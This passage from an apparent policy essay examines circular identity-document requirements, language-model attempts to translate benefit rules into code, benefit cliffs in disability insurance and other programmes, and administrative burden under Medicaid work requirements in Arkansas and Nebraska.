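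This shortcut can fail when one step uses up or removes something another step needs. Suppose a person has $30, and a birth certificate and a photo ID cost $25 each. She can afford either but not both. Or suppose a fee waiver is open only to people without bank accounts, and she loses it by opening one. If the procedure ignores these conflicts, it will report some things as obtainable when they aren't. When it reports that a document is unobtainable, it will still be correct, because ignoring a conflict can only make more documents look obtainable. An agency could therefore use the fast check to find the certain traps, then run a slower search over whole sequences of steps for the cases that pass.

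### When the document arrives too late

As with Rosa's appeal, a document is no use if it arrives after the deadline. Here the deadline is the end of the cure period, the time a person has to supply missing proof before a decision takes effect. The procedure can account for this by recording the earliest date the person can get each document. For each set of prerequisites, it takes the day the last one arrives and adds the processing time. If there are several sets, it uses the earliest resulting date.

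Suppose the cure period is 30 days and the passport holder applies for her birth certificate and her bank account today. The certificate takes 42 days. The account takes 5 days, and the first statement arrives 20 days after that, on day 25. Photo ID takes a week once she has both papers, so she gets it on day 49, 19 days too late. Even if the certificate took only two weeks, she would have to wait for the bank statement and would get her ID on day 32. The first version of the check found that she could get every document, but it didn't include dates and so missed that she would lose her benefits.

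Replacing identity documents can take a long time even when the requirements aren't circular. New Hampshire Public Radio's *The ID dilemma* (2024) describes Jeffrey Tempest, who reached a shelter with a birth certificate as his only identification after someone stole his backpack. He needed five months and a case manager's help to get an ID. A replacement Social Security card generally takes around ten days to arrive by post, according to the State of Hawaii's *Identification and Vital Documents*. A SNAP applicant may get as few as ten days to produce missing proof.

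The Social Security Administration does not accept photocopies, so an applicant who applies by mail may have to send her original birth certificate. She can't show it at the licensing office while it is away, so she has to make the two applications one after the other, even if it seems possible to make them at the same time. Her proof of address can also become too old in the meantime if the office requires a recent statement. A model that includes dates has to account for both effects, or its estimated dates for getting the documents will be too early.

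### Getting the requirements out of the manuals

The procedure takes only a few lines of code, but filling in the table is much harder. The most serious mistakes are leaving out an alternative, which makes the program report traps that don't exist, and leaving out a prerequisite, which makes it miss real ones.

Governments have been working on a broader version of this task called "rules as code", which means publishing an official version of a law or regulation that computers can run. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice to a 2018 New Zealand programme. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year, and the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in a language called Catala. Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), a study by Georgetown University researchers, found that no US government agency was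 publishing its eligibility code as open source.

#### The Georgetown experiments

The Georgetown team ran four experiments, mostly in 2024, on whether language models could turn SNAP and Medicaid policy into code. They used GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which are far behind current models. The kinds of errors they found are more likely to still apply than the error rates.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the models eligibility questions without giving them any documents. Two people scored the answers from 1 to 5. Answers about who qualifies for a programme averaged 4.2 for being current and specific to the state but only 2.0 for completeness.

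The second experiment gave GPT-4o the official manuals, some over 1,000 pages long, through a system that retrieves relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model answered 19 prompts for each of 12 combinations of state and programme, 228 in all. Average accuracy was above 4 for every combination. Completeness ranged from 3.16 for SNAP in California to 1.74 in Georgia, where one answer gave an age range of 53 to 59 as a condition of eligibility. The scorers were not experts in the states' policies, so these numbers are approximate. But an accurate, incomplete answer is particularly bad for finding traps, because the line that would reveal the trap could be missing from the table even if every line in it is true.

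For the third experiment, the researchers wrote a template listing the rules they wanted, such as the income limit for each household size, and asked GPT-4o to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got none of the income and asset limits right without the manuals, but with them it got every rule right except in a few cases. One error was Georgia's certification period, for which the model gave an answer even though the researchers' document collection lacked the relevant passage.

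These good results depended on the template. When the team asked the model to find the rules itself, the output was unreliable and changed with the wording of the prompt. A template works well for income limits, because everybody knows that a programme has one, but it is less useful for circular requirements, where the hard part is discovering that a prerequisite exists.

In the fourth experiment, GPT-4o had to turn a passage from Georgia's SNAP manual into a working program that decides whether an applicant must register for work. The researchers tried a simple prompt, a detailed prompt and a chain of three prompts that went from summary to outline to code. The detailed prompt produced the best program, though it was only partly correct. The simple prompt produced code that looked up a person's school status without ever collecting it. The chain did worst because each stage passed on its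 mistakes, and the final program did not run.

Two of the chain's mistakes would corrupt a table of prerequisites. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register and left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline exempted every carer, although the manual exempts only those caring for a young child or an incapacitated person. The first mistake would make a trap detector miss exemptions that people have, and the second would make it assume an exemption that some carers lack.

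#### Later attempts, and ways to check them

In most newer systems, a language model translates the rules and an ordinary program applies them. Simpson and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such a system, argue for this division. They tested models on applicants who failed the main route to eligibility but qualified by an exception. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented law on spacecraft crews. It failed all 70 repeat trials of the other seven, each time refusing someone who qualified. A prompt written to fix the problem cut the wrong refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrong approvals.

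By April, most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed. The leading models also made no mistakes on two real British immigration requirements with simpler exceptions, so the evidence doesn't show that current models can't follow exceptions. A more lasting concern is that an agency's results could change even if nobody changed the rules. The company's own engine matched the expected answer in all 225 scenarios, but it was running rules the team had already settled on as correct, so its perfect score doesn't show whether a model can extract the right rules from a manual.

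In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to translate the regulations for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, into logical constraints. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, then compared them with the agency's explanations in 50 appeal cases. The researchers created invalid explanations by keeping the stated reason and reversing the outcome, so that a household would be "eligible" because its income was too high. The system classified about 98 per cent of the cases correctly. It was less precise in identifying which provision was at fault, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

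Subtler errors would be harder to catch than a reversed outcome, which is an obvious contradiction. Even a perfect version of this system would approve the notice that closed Rosa's case.

An agency could find some errors in a translation of a statute into logic without a correct version to compare it with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate Texas statutes into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. If the two logical versions differ, something went wrong in translation. This check can't detect an exemption that the model dropped in the first translation, since the English version and the second logical version will both lack it.

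Comparing independent translations would catch some of those omissions. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law and used a solver to find cases where two encodings gave different answers. Even encodings with closely matching structures gave different answers in many cases. For example, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a certain use of biometric categorisation in policing, a question that also divides legal commentators. For a table of prerequisites, an agency could run the obtainable-documents procedure on several translations and ask a lawyer to review only the documents that are obtainable under some translations but not others. The comparison would miss a footnote that every model overlooked.

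Records of real decisions provide a more independent test. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, encoded the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized and compared the results with what listed companies had disclosed over 10,901 firm-years. Agreement rose from 83 to 86 per cent to 89 to 90 per cent when Bae added a transitional provision that lets some firms keep their old status until a fixed date. The provision is in an addendum to the law, where a person or a model could easily overlook it.

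Benefits agencies could do the same. If the table shows no way to get a birth certificate without photo ID, but the registry's records show that fifty people got one without it, the table is missing a route. Finding no such cases is harder to interpret, because the route may be closed, nobody may have known to try it, or clerks may have been refusing people unlawfully, as they did with food stamps.

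### Circles that cross agencies

Suppose Rosa's benefits office has translated its own manual perfectly and runs the procedure on her case. The manual doesn't cover how the licensing office issues cards, so the program needs an assumption about who can get one. If the assumption is that anyone can, the program will report that Rosa can re-enrol. If the assumption is that nobody can, it will report a trap for every person whose card has expired, including those who could renew it that afternoon.

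The cycle appears only when someone reads the rules of the benefits office, the licensing office and the hostel together, and none of the three has a duty to do that. De Jong found the same pattern in the Kafka Brigade's cases. According to a summary from Harvard Kennedy School, he draws on fourteen of them in *Dealing with Dysfunction* (de Jong, 2016) to argue that the worst dysfunction occurs where several organisations share responsibility for a problem and none is primarily responsible for solving it.

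The same limit would apply to any AI tool that has only one programme's rules. Code for America (2026), a public-services non-profit, is developing tools with Anthropic to help caseworkers administer benefits, starting with SNAP.

Some requirements are not in any benefits manual. Tompkins reports that new security measures at Social Security buildings kept out people without photo ID, including some who wanted to apply for disability and old-age payments that did not require it. A complete translation of the eligibility rules would not have included this entry requirement.

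An agency can find these circles without every rulebook in the country by starting from the document a person lacks, looking up what the issuer requires, and working backwards until it reaches things the person already has or can't get. For the man in Fairfax, the rules of two offices were enough. Rosa's case needs three sets of rules, and if the hostel has never written down its policy on letters, someone will have to call and ask.

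## Benefit cliffs: when earning more leaves a person worse off

Suppose Rosa finally gets her card and her assistance back, then finds a part-time job. Her manager offers her ten more hours a week. Her papers are in order and she has no deadline to meet, but she turns the hours down because the extra pay would put her over an income limit, and she would lose more in benefits than she gained in wages.

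A benefit cliff is an income point at which a small rise in earnings causes a larger loss of benefits. A milder version is the plateau, which the Atlanta Fed's *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes as a loss of benefits that cancels most of a raise. On a ramp, the programme withdraws the benefit gradually, so each extra dollar earned still leaves the person noticeably better off.

The effective marginal tax rate puts all three on one scale. It is the share of an extra unit of earnings that a person loses to taxes and reduced benefits together:

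effective marginal tax rate = 1 − (change in net resources ÷ change in earnings)

Net resources are earnings plus benefits minus taxes. If a woman earns $100 more and ends up $60 better off, her effective marginal tax rate is 40 per cent. The rate is close to 100 per cent on a plateau and above 100 per cent at a cliff. It can also be negative, because some programmes pay people more when they earn more.

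### A cliff and a ramp in disability insurance

In 2021, Social Security Disability Insurance treated monthly earnings above $1,310 as a sign that a person could do substantial work. (The Social Security Administration's *What's New in 2026?* lists a 2026 limit of $1,690 for people who aren't blind.) Ignoring taxes and the grace periods that delay the cliff, a woman with a monthly benefit of $1,035 who earned $1,310 would have $2,345 in all. If she earned one dollar more, she would lose the benefit and have $1,311. She would have to earn $2,345, or 79 per cent more than the limit, to be as well off as she was at the limit.

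Her effective marginal tax rate depends on the size of the raise. A raise from $1,300 to $1,400 costs her $1,035 in benefits for $100 in pay, a rate of 1,035 per cent. A raise to $2,400 costs her the same $1,035 for $1,100 in pay, a rate of 94 per cent. If she earns only $5 more, the rate is zero, but she is then $5 from the cliff.

The Social Security Administration has tested a ramp as a replacement. It reduced the benefit by $1 for every $2 of monthly earnings above $940. The table compares the two rules for the same woman, using the benefit and limits in Levere, Wittenburg and Jones, in *Can changes in disability insurance work incentives influence beneficiary employment?*

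| Monthly earnings | Total under the cliff | Total under the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1,535 | $1,535 |
| $1,100 | $2,135 | $2,055 |
| $1,310 | $2,345 | $2,160 |
| $1,600 | $1,600 | $2,305 |
| $2,345 | $2,345 | $2,677.50 |
| $3,010 | $3,010 | $3,010 |

The ramp leaves her better off if she earns between $1,310 and $3,010 a month, but worse off by as much as $185 a month if she earns between $940 and $1,310. It also hurts people who have just started working. Under the old rules, beneficiaries keep the full benefit for nine months no matter how much they earn, so someone who has just started a job paying $1,600 a month would have $2,635. The ramp took effect at once and would leave that person with $2,305.

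The ramp also weakens some people's incentive to work. Someone already earning $1,600 without a benefit keeps every extra dollar under the old rules. Under the ramp, she receives $705 a month in benefits for doing the same job but loses 50 cents of each further dollar she earns. Standard economic theory predicts that she will work less.

### How many people face high rates

*The Marginal Net Taxation of Americans' Labor Supply* (Altig, Auerbach and colleagues, 2020) ran households from a national survey through software that applies the tax and benefit rules of 2018. The software covers more than 500 programmes, counting each state's version separately. The study added $1,000 to each household's earnings in the simulation and calculated how much the household would pay in extra taxes and lose in benefits, both that year and over its members' remaining lives. The lifetime rates are usually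 higher, because a household that saves part of the money may later pay tax on the returns or exceed a savings limit.

Among the fifth of households with the fewest lifetime resources, the median lifetime rate was 37.5 per cent, compared with 43.1 per cent for all households. But one in ten of these poorer households faced a rate above 70 per cent, and 5.1 per cent faced a rate above 100 per cent, so earning an extra $1,000 would leave them with less over a lifetime. In the most extreme case, a household would lose more than $200,000. Another 4.5 per cent had negative rates, meaning they would gain more than the $1,000 they earned. In states that have not expanded Medicaid, for instance, earning slightly more can qualify a person for thousands of dollars in insurance subsidies.

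The median is fairly low partly because many households don't claim everything they could. If they all claimed everything, the median lifetime rate for the poorest fifth would rise to 48.8 per cent, and 21.1 per cent of them would face rates above 75 per cent. An agency that helps people claim every benefit they qualify for will therefore move some of them closer to a cliff.

Altig and colleagues calculated incentives and deliberately left out how people respond to them. Their study therefore can't show that rates above 70 per cent lock people out of work, although they describe the rates that way.

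WashU's *Public benefits ‘cliffs’ can trap low-wage workers, study finds* reports that a single mother of two in St. Louis who receives a common set of benefits could go from earning $34,000 a year to $80,000 and be no better off. Within that range, a raise from $31 to $33 an hour would bring her $4,160 a year and cost her nearly $15,000 in childcare aid. The childcare loss alone is about 360 per cent of the raise.

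### What workers report doing

In November and December 2023, a Washington University team surveyed 2,511 workers with incomes below 250 per cent of the federal poverty line. Roll, Miller and Despard (2025) report in *The Impact of Benefits Cliffs and Asset Limits on Low-Wage Workers* that 21.8 per cent of the 1,174 respondents in at least one public programme had done something to stay eligible. Most often, they had declined extra hours (11.1 per cent of the 1,174), kept their savings under a limit (9.1 per cent), declined a raise or promotion (8.4 per cent) or declined a job offer (8.3 per cent). Another step, taken by 7.6 per cent, was to change their family structure, for example by not marrying. More than half of those who had acted to stay eligible had done so in several ways.

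This finding has since circulated widely. The 2026 WashU announcement gives the share as nearly 22 per cent, or roughly 4 million workers. *When getting ahead means falling behind* (Roll and Despard, 2026) summarises results from the same survey project. The Atlanta Fed cites the 2025 brief when it writes that more than one in five workers have acted to avoid a cliff. These publications should count as one piece of evidence, because none reports a new survey that repeated the result.

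The 22 per cent includes people who only limited their savings or put off a wedding, so the share who held down their earnings is smaller. But the survey covered workers, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped working to keep a benefit. It also recorded the reasons people gave for acting, without checking whether a cliff was near. Roll and colleagues note that confusing rules can make people fear a cliff that they are nowhere close to.

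The share of people who said they had acted to keep a benefit doesn't closely track the size of its cliff. About a quarter of people receiving Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a cash programme for poor families with children, had done so, as had 19.8 per cent of those on disability insurance. For childcare aid, which produced the large loss in the St. Louis example, the figure was 4.8 per cent. Perhaps few of those parents earned enough to be near the limit. Some of the programme groups were also very small, the smallest having only 42 people.

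### The disability-insurance trial

If benefit cliffs keep people from earning more, removing one should raise earnings. To test this, the Social Security Administration invited more than 400,000 disability beneficiaries in eight states to try the ramp, which reduces benefits gradually as earnings rise. Of the 10,070 who volunteered, it randomly assigned 6,700 to the ramp and left the other 3,370 under the old rules.

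Earnings, benefits and total income didn't change measurably. Over 2019 and 2020, the ramp group earned an average of $5,028 a year and the comparison group $4,954. After statistical adjustment, the difference was $74 (95 per cent confidence interval −$314 to $462).

One explanation is that many participants didn't know what had changed. After two years, only 46 per cent of the ramp group understood the ramp's central rule, that high enough earnings would reduce their benefits, even though counsellors had contacted them at the start to explain the rules. The comparison group understood the old rules no better, and just 28 per cent of them knew that they had a trial work period.

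The ramp also made payments harder to predict. Beneficiaries had to report changes in their earnings month by month, and many reported late. About 74 per cent of those whose earnings reached the ramp in 2019 were overpaid and owed the money back. The typical total was $482, whereas overpayments under the old rules are rare but typically exceed $9,000. Still, a person who keeps getting bills for past months will find it hard to work out how much they will gain by working a shift next month.

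Many participants may have been unable to work more. Around 90 per cent said at the start that a physical or mental condition made working difficult, and more than half of the comparison group earned nothing in either year. The second year also coincided with the pandemic.

Levere and colleagues also split participants by what they had earned before the trial. Among the 2,444 who had earned something but stayed under the ramp's starting point, the share who went on to earn more than about $15,000 a year rose by 4.4 percentage points, from 11.6 per cent. The increase remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. In simple theory, these people should not have changed what they earned, because neither rule affected them at their old earnings. But they may have been keeping their earnings well below a cliff they feared, and more than half of all participants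 had said that fear of losing benefits made it difficult to work.

The trial provides very little evidence about people already at the cliff. Only 290 participants had recently had their benefits suspended for earning too much. The estimated effect on their earnings was a gain of $783 a year, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about $4,000 to a gain of about $5,600. The trial's precise average comes mostly from people far from the limit, including 6,562 who had earned nothing the year before.

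### Bunching, and mistaking a ramp for a cliff

The distribution of earnings can also show whether people respond to a limit. If they adjust their earnings to avoid crossing it, more of them should earn just below it than just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Levere and colleagues cite research finding clear bunching below an earnings threshold in Austria's disability programme, but two American studies found that bunching was rare at the limit for disability insurance. An American beneficiary has less reason to stop exactly at the limit because she can exceed it for months before losing anything. She may also have to choose between full-time work and none.

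In states that expanded Medicaid, adults qualify with incomes up to 138 per cent of the poverty line, and one month of low income may be enough to qualify. Li (2025), in *Does Medicaid Expansion Lead to Income Adjustment?*, found that between 2014 and 2016, childless adults just above the threshold reduced earnings in their lowest month by 39 percentage points of the poverty line, or about $700 for a two-person household. A study of annual earnings could easily miss this reduction. But the effect was largest when the federal penalty for being uninsured was highest, and it weakened after the penalty fell to zero, so the cliff probably wasn't the only cause. The estimate is also far larger than most earlier ones, several of which found no effect, so it deserves some caution until other researchers find the same effect in administrative records.

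People also keep their earnings just below ramps, where benefits shrink gradually, though they have much less reason to than at a cliff. Social Security has an earnings test for people who claim retirement benefits early. In 2019, it withheld $1 in benefits for every $2 that most of them earned above $17,640 a year. Social Security later raises their benefits to make up for the money withheld. Because of a quirk in how it calculates that increase, earning slightly more than the limit can pay better than earning slightly less.

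*Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examined tax records for 53 million people. It found that at ages 63 and 64, people clustered just below the limit but not just above it, the opposite of what these rules should produce. Many of those just below the limit had earned far more at 61, so they had cut their work by more than a few hours.

The researchers attribute the clustering to "spotlighting", in which people hear that the programme takes half and assume they will lose half their whole benefit as soon as they pass the limit. Extreme dislike of losing benefits could cause similar clustering, but it would not make people more likely to stop working as soon as their expected earnings crossed the limit. Gelber and colleagues found a small drop in employment at exactly that point. If they are right, replacing a cliff with a gradual reduction will help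 less than expected unless people also learn that the reduction is gradual.

### Why the simulation, the survey and the trial can all be right

Altig and colleagues calculated how much an extra $1,000 of earnings would be worth. In its survey, the Washington University team counted people who said they had ever limited their work, by any amount, to keep a benefit. The trial measured how much average earnings changed when one programme altered one rule. A worker who turned down a single weekend shift to keep a benefit would be counted in the survey but would barely change the trial's average.

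If the ramp led one trial participant in ten to earn $2,000 a year more and nobody else's earnings changed, average earnings would rise by $200, well inside the trial's margin of error. The ramp also left other programmes' cliffs in place. About 18 per cent of the participants received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a means-tested payment with its own limits on income and savings.

The trial rules out a large gain in average earnings from this reform within two years, among volunteers who were keener to work than most beneficiaries. Effects could still be large for the few people close to the limit, or in programmes whose recipients have steadier jobs. Most people in the trial had no earnings, so it is a poor guide to what the mother in St. Louis, who works full time, would do.

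### Is a cliff a trap?

A benefit cliff can make someone poorer without trapping her. She is trapped if she can't meet her needs either by going back to the benefit or by earning enough to do without it.

Disability insurance lets people return to benefits for years after they start working. A beneficiary can earn above the limit in nine months out of any 60 and keep her full benefit. During the next 36 months, she gets her full benefit for each month she is under the limit and, after a three-month grace period, nothing for each month she is over it. If she is still over the limit when the 36 months end, her benefit terminates, but for another 60 months she can ask for expedited reinstatement. Someone who works above the limit from the start therefore has at least 105 months, almost nine years, in which she may be able to return to benefits if the work doesn't last. Being over the limit is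 not an absorbing state during those years, so the cliff isn't a trap in the strict sense. Most beneficiaries don't know about the trial period, which is a serious problem, but one of administrative burden.

Other programmes offer less protection. The trial work period does not apply to SSI, according to SSA's *Earnings trigger a trial work period*. Housing vouchers are worse, because only about 11 per cent of eligible people have one, by Altig and colleagues' count. A family that earns too much to keep its voucher and then loses the job will be eligible again, but may wait years for another or never get one.

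Losing one benefit can also endanger another. *A Cancer Survivor Hoped To Work* (Houghton, 2026) reports on Taya Hailstone, a 19-year-old in Montana with lasting organ and nerve damage from childhood cancer. She gave up her Social Security disability payments because she hoped to work and save more than the rules allow. When state officials learned that the payments had stopped, they ended her disability coverage under Medicaid without asking her doctors for records, and moved her to the children's programme three months before she became too old for it. She is still too ill to work consistently. She has kept her coverage while she appeals, so she isn't trapped yet. If she loses, whether she is trapped will depend on whether she can requalify. An administrator who reviewed only the rules for her original payments could not determine that.

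People can also get stuck below a cliff. Suppose the mother in St. Louis could eventually earn $45 an hour, but only after two years at $33. During those years she would be at least $10,800 a year worse off than she is now, so she could reach the better job only if she had savings or a relative who could lend her the money. She may not be able to save beforehand, because some programmes cut off people whose assets exceed a limit, which for a single person on SSI is $2,000.

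### What a warning would have to take into account

Before warning Rosa about those ten extra hours, an AI administrator would have to calculate her household's net resources at her current pay and at the new pay, then try higher pay levels to find where she breaks even. Checking only the next dollar isn't enough, as the disability example showed, because the rate just below a cliff can be zero.

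The calculation has to cover every programme the household uses. If Rosa earns another dollar, she might pay 15 cents more in tax, lose 25 cents of food aid, and pay 30 cents more in rent and 35 cents more for childcare. Each office would see only a gradual change under its own rules, but Rosa would lose $1.05 for every extra dollar she earned. In practice, the administrator can't simply add the rates, because one programme may count another's payments as income, and so has to apply all the rules together.

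It also needs to know which benefits she actually receives, because counting any others would overstate her losses in the warning. It needs dates too, because a programme may not act on a raise until her next renewal. That delay could leave her with several good months followed by a sudden loss, or with a debt if she should have reported the raise sooner. Finally, it has to work out how she could get each benefit back if the job ended.

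Too many people already believe in benefit cliffs that don't exist, and an administrator could add to the problem by leaving out the trial work period. If it told a disability beneficiary only that earning $1,400 would cost her $1,035 a month, she might refuse a job that she could have tried for nine months without losing any benefits.

Writing all these rules into software takes a lot of work. Altig and colleagues relied on a company with five engineers working full-time on their software, which still lacked the county-level information needed to calculate some housing and childcare benefits exactly. Agencies can start from the Atlanta Fed's database of programme rules and its free calculators, which estimate how a household's resources change as its earnings rise.

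### Calculators and transitional aid

Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee have adopted the Atlanta Fed's tools. Florida requires its workforce board to have counsellors use one with clients. The Atlanta Fed's review gives no figures on whether people who see a calculator's results go on to earn more. The disability trial gives reason to doubt that they do, since its participants had counsellors too and most still misunderstood the rule. A calculator does give a person her own numbers, which may be easier to remember than a rule. But if it correctly shows that a raise would leave her worse off, it may be sensible for her to turn the raise down.

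Changing the payments avoids that problem. Florida now offers childcare aid to families earning up to the state's median income, with fees that rise as they earn more; the main federal programme stops at 85 per cent of the median. Other places are trying temporary aid. In Onondaga County, New York, families leaving TANF receive the amount of their old benefit for 12 months and half that amount for another year. Ohio's pilot pays participants up to $8,000 for reaching milestones. A Tennessee project replaces lost benefits in proportion to what each family loses, so support falls gradually for as long as the money lasts.

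Temporary aid works best for someone whose pay will keep rising. A family that is still below the break-even point when the payments stop will face the same cliff a year or two later. The Atlanta Fed mentions promising results from pilots in the Seattle area, which gave people in job programmes $500 to $1,000 a month and benefits counselling. It doesn't say how much their earnings changed or what they would have earned without the help. Tennessee plans to have a calculator in all its public job centres by the end of 2026 and to track what happens to the workers.

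## Administrative burden: when a way through exists but few complete it

Suppose Rosa turns down the extra hours and keeps working 25 hours a week. Her state starts requiring adults on Medicaid to work at least 80 hours a month, which she already does. To keep her insurance, she has to open a letter, realise that it applies to her, create an online account, upload two payslips and answer a follow-up question, all within 30 days. No step depends on a later one and none costs money, so a check of what she can obtain would not flag her case, yet many people in her position lose their insurance.

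*Administrative Burden* (2018), by the public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, sorts the work of dealing with a programme into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and what it requires. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews, travel and fees. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of control that comes with having to explain one's life to an official.

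Learning costs can affect even people a rule doesn't cover. According to Nebraska health department (DHHS) notes of a members' meeting, some people thought elderly Nebraskans would have to meet the state's new work requirement, which stops at age 64. Herd and Moynihan argue that burdens are often a political choice, since legislators who can't cut a programme openly can make it harder to use.

### How small losses add up

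If 90 per cent of the people who reach each step complete it, 81 per cent complete two steps and only 53 per cent complete six. The table gives the share who finish.

| Share completing each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

Cutting a six-step process to three steps does about as much good as halving the failure rate at every step.

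These averages can hide a group that usually fails to finish. Suppose half of the applicants complete every step and the other half have an 80 per cent chance at each. At the first step, 90 per cent succeed. Over six steps, 63 per cent of all applicants finish, but only 26 per cent of the second group do. By the sixth step the success rate has risen to 95 per cent, because most of the people who struggle have already dropped out. An agency that surveyed people at the end would conclude that the process was easy.

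Someone with a 26 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts. A hard route is therefore a trap only if the need expires first or one of the steps is impossible, such as a telephone interview for a man who has no phone.

### What happens when an agency adds or removes a step

Massachusetts used to place people who qualified for free health insurance in a plan if they didn't choose one. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that enrolment fell by 33 per cent when the state stopped doing this and people had to choose for themselves.

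An experiment in Los Angeles made one step of applying for SNAP easier. Applicants normally wait for a caseworker to call and interview them, and they can lose the application if they miss the call. Eric Giannella, Tatiana Homonoff and colleagues randomly gave some of about 65,000 applicants the option of phoning for the interview at a time that suited them (*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, 2024). Approvals rose by 6 percentage points under the same eligibility rules.

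Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) studied a larger obstacle in *Who Is Screened Out?* Since 2000, the Social Security Administration has closed more than 100 of the field offices that help people apply for disability benefits. Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose office closed later. After a closure, applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16 per cent. The two numbers would have fallen about equally if the people who gave up had been typical applicants, so the closures disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey.

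### Arkansas, 2018

In June 2018, Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to work or do similar activities for 80 hours a month, starting with people in their thirties and forties. The state used its own data to exempt some of them, and the rest had to report their hours every month, at first only through a website that closed overnight. Anyone who missed three months in a calendar year lost coverage until the following January. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of the year, and a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

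Benjamin Sommers, Anna Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states before and after Arkansas introduced its work requirement. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the share without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent, but employment did not rise. More than 95 per cent of the people the requirement targeted seemed either to meet it already or to qualify for an exemption, and a third had heard nothing about it.

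The 95 per cent figure is self-reported, and interviewers couldn't check payslips. Even if the true figure were 80 per cent, most of those at risk would have been people the rule was supposed to leave alone. In a follow-up study a year later, Sommers and another team found that most of the lost coverage had returned after the ruling, which is further evidence that the policy caused the loss. More than half of those who had lost Medicaid had put off care because of the cost.

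### Nebraska since May 2026

The federal budget law of July 2025 extends a similar requirement to most states. It applies to adults who have Medicaid through their state's expansion of the programme. Each month they must work, study or volunteer for 80 hours, or earn at least $580, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children under 14, pregnant women and people who are medically frail are among those exempt.

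Nebraska introduced Medicaid work requirements early, applying them to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing enrollees from 1 July. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, asked "Why wait?" and said the rules would help people move towards economic stability (*Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early*, Tradeoffs, 2026).

Diana and Mudumala (2026) estimated in *A Closer Look at Nebraska* that about 65 per cent of the adults without dependent children who could face the requirement were already working 80 hours a month or studying, so most would have had little to change. The state first looks for proof in records it can access. These include Medicaid claims and data from credit rating agencies, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. Gonshorowski said the state could check 74 per cent of people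 automatically, according to Becker's *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*.

Everyone else gets a request for information. They have 30 days from receiving it to respond, according to Nebraska DHHS (2026), and federal law requires coverage to continue in the meantime. That is generous compared with the ten days a SNAP applicant may get. The amount of proof required is also modest. Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements* explains that an enrollee renewing in 2026 needs only one qualifying month since the last renewal.

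Nebraska's first figures, released in September, showed that at least 1,090 people had lost Medicaid coverage or failed to get it, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). Of those who lost coverage at renewal, 92 per cent had not supplied the information the state asked for. The same was true of 84 per cent of applicants whose reasons were clear, but another 4,434 applicants had failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category the state hasn't explained. In late November, Galewitz (2026) also concluded from the state's data that paperwork was the main obstacle, in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*.

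A missing document doesn't prove that the person qualified. Some people may have ignored the request because they knew they wouldn't qualify, or because they had found other insurance. Nebraska doesn't yet have an equivalent of the Arkansas survey, so nobody knows how many of the 92 per cent were eligible.

The state calls the rollout very successful. A spokesperson told NPR, in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), that 93 per cent of existing enrollees had kept their coverage and that 86 per cent of affected applicants had met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion. But most enrollees didn't have to do anything. If the state did check 74 per cent of them automatically, the 7 per cent who lost coverage came almost entirely from the other 26 per cent, so more than a quarter of the people who had to respond lost their insurance. Applicants probably did worse than enrollees because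 people who aren't yet on Medicaid have no Medicaid claims for the state to search.

Losses will also accumulate, because renewals will come every six months from 2027. If 7 per cent of those still covered lost coverage at each of five renewals and nobody returned, about 21,000 of the 70,000 people subject to the rule would have lost it by the end of 2028. Michigan Public reports a higher estimate of 30,000, which may also count applicants whom the state turns away. The real number will also depend on how many people return and whether those who pass one check tend to pass the next.

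Eli McCreary of Omaha, who was 64, learned in June that he had kidney cancer. A hospital then told him that he no longer had Medicaid, and a call-centre representative said he hadn't fulfilled his work requirement. He told NPR that he could hardly walk or breathe. He cancelled a CT scan and missed seeing a specialist who visits Omaha only periodically, which delayed him by another month.

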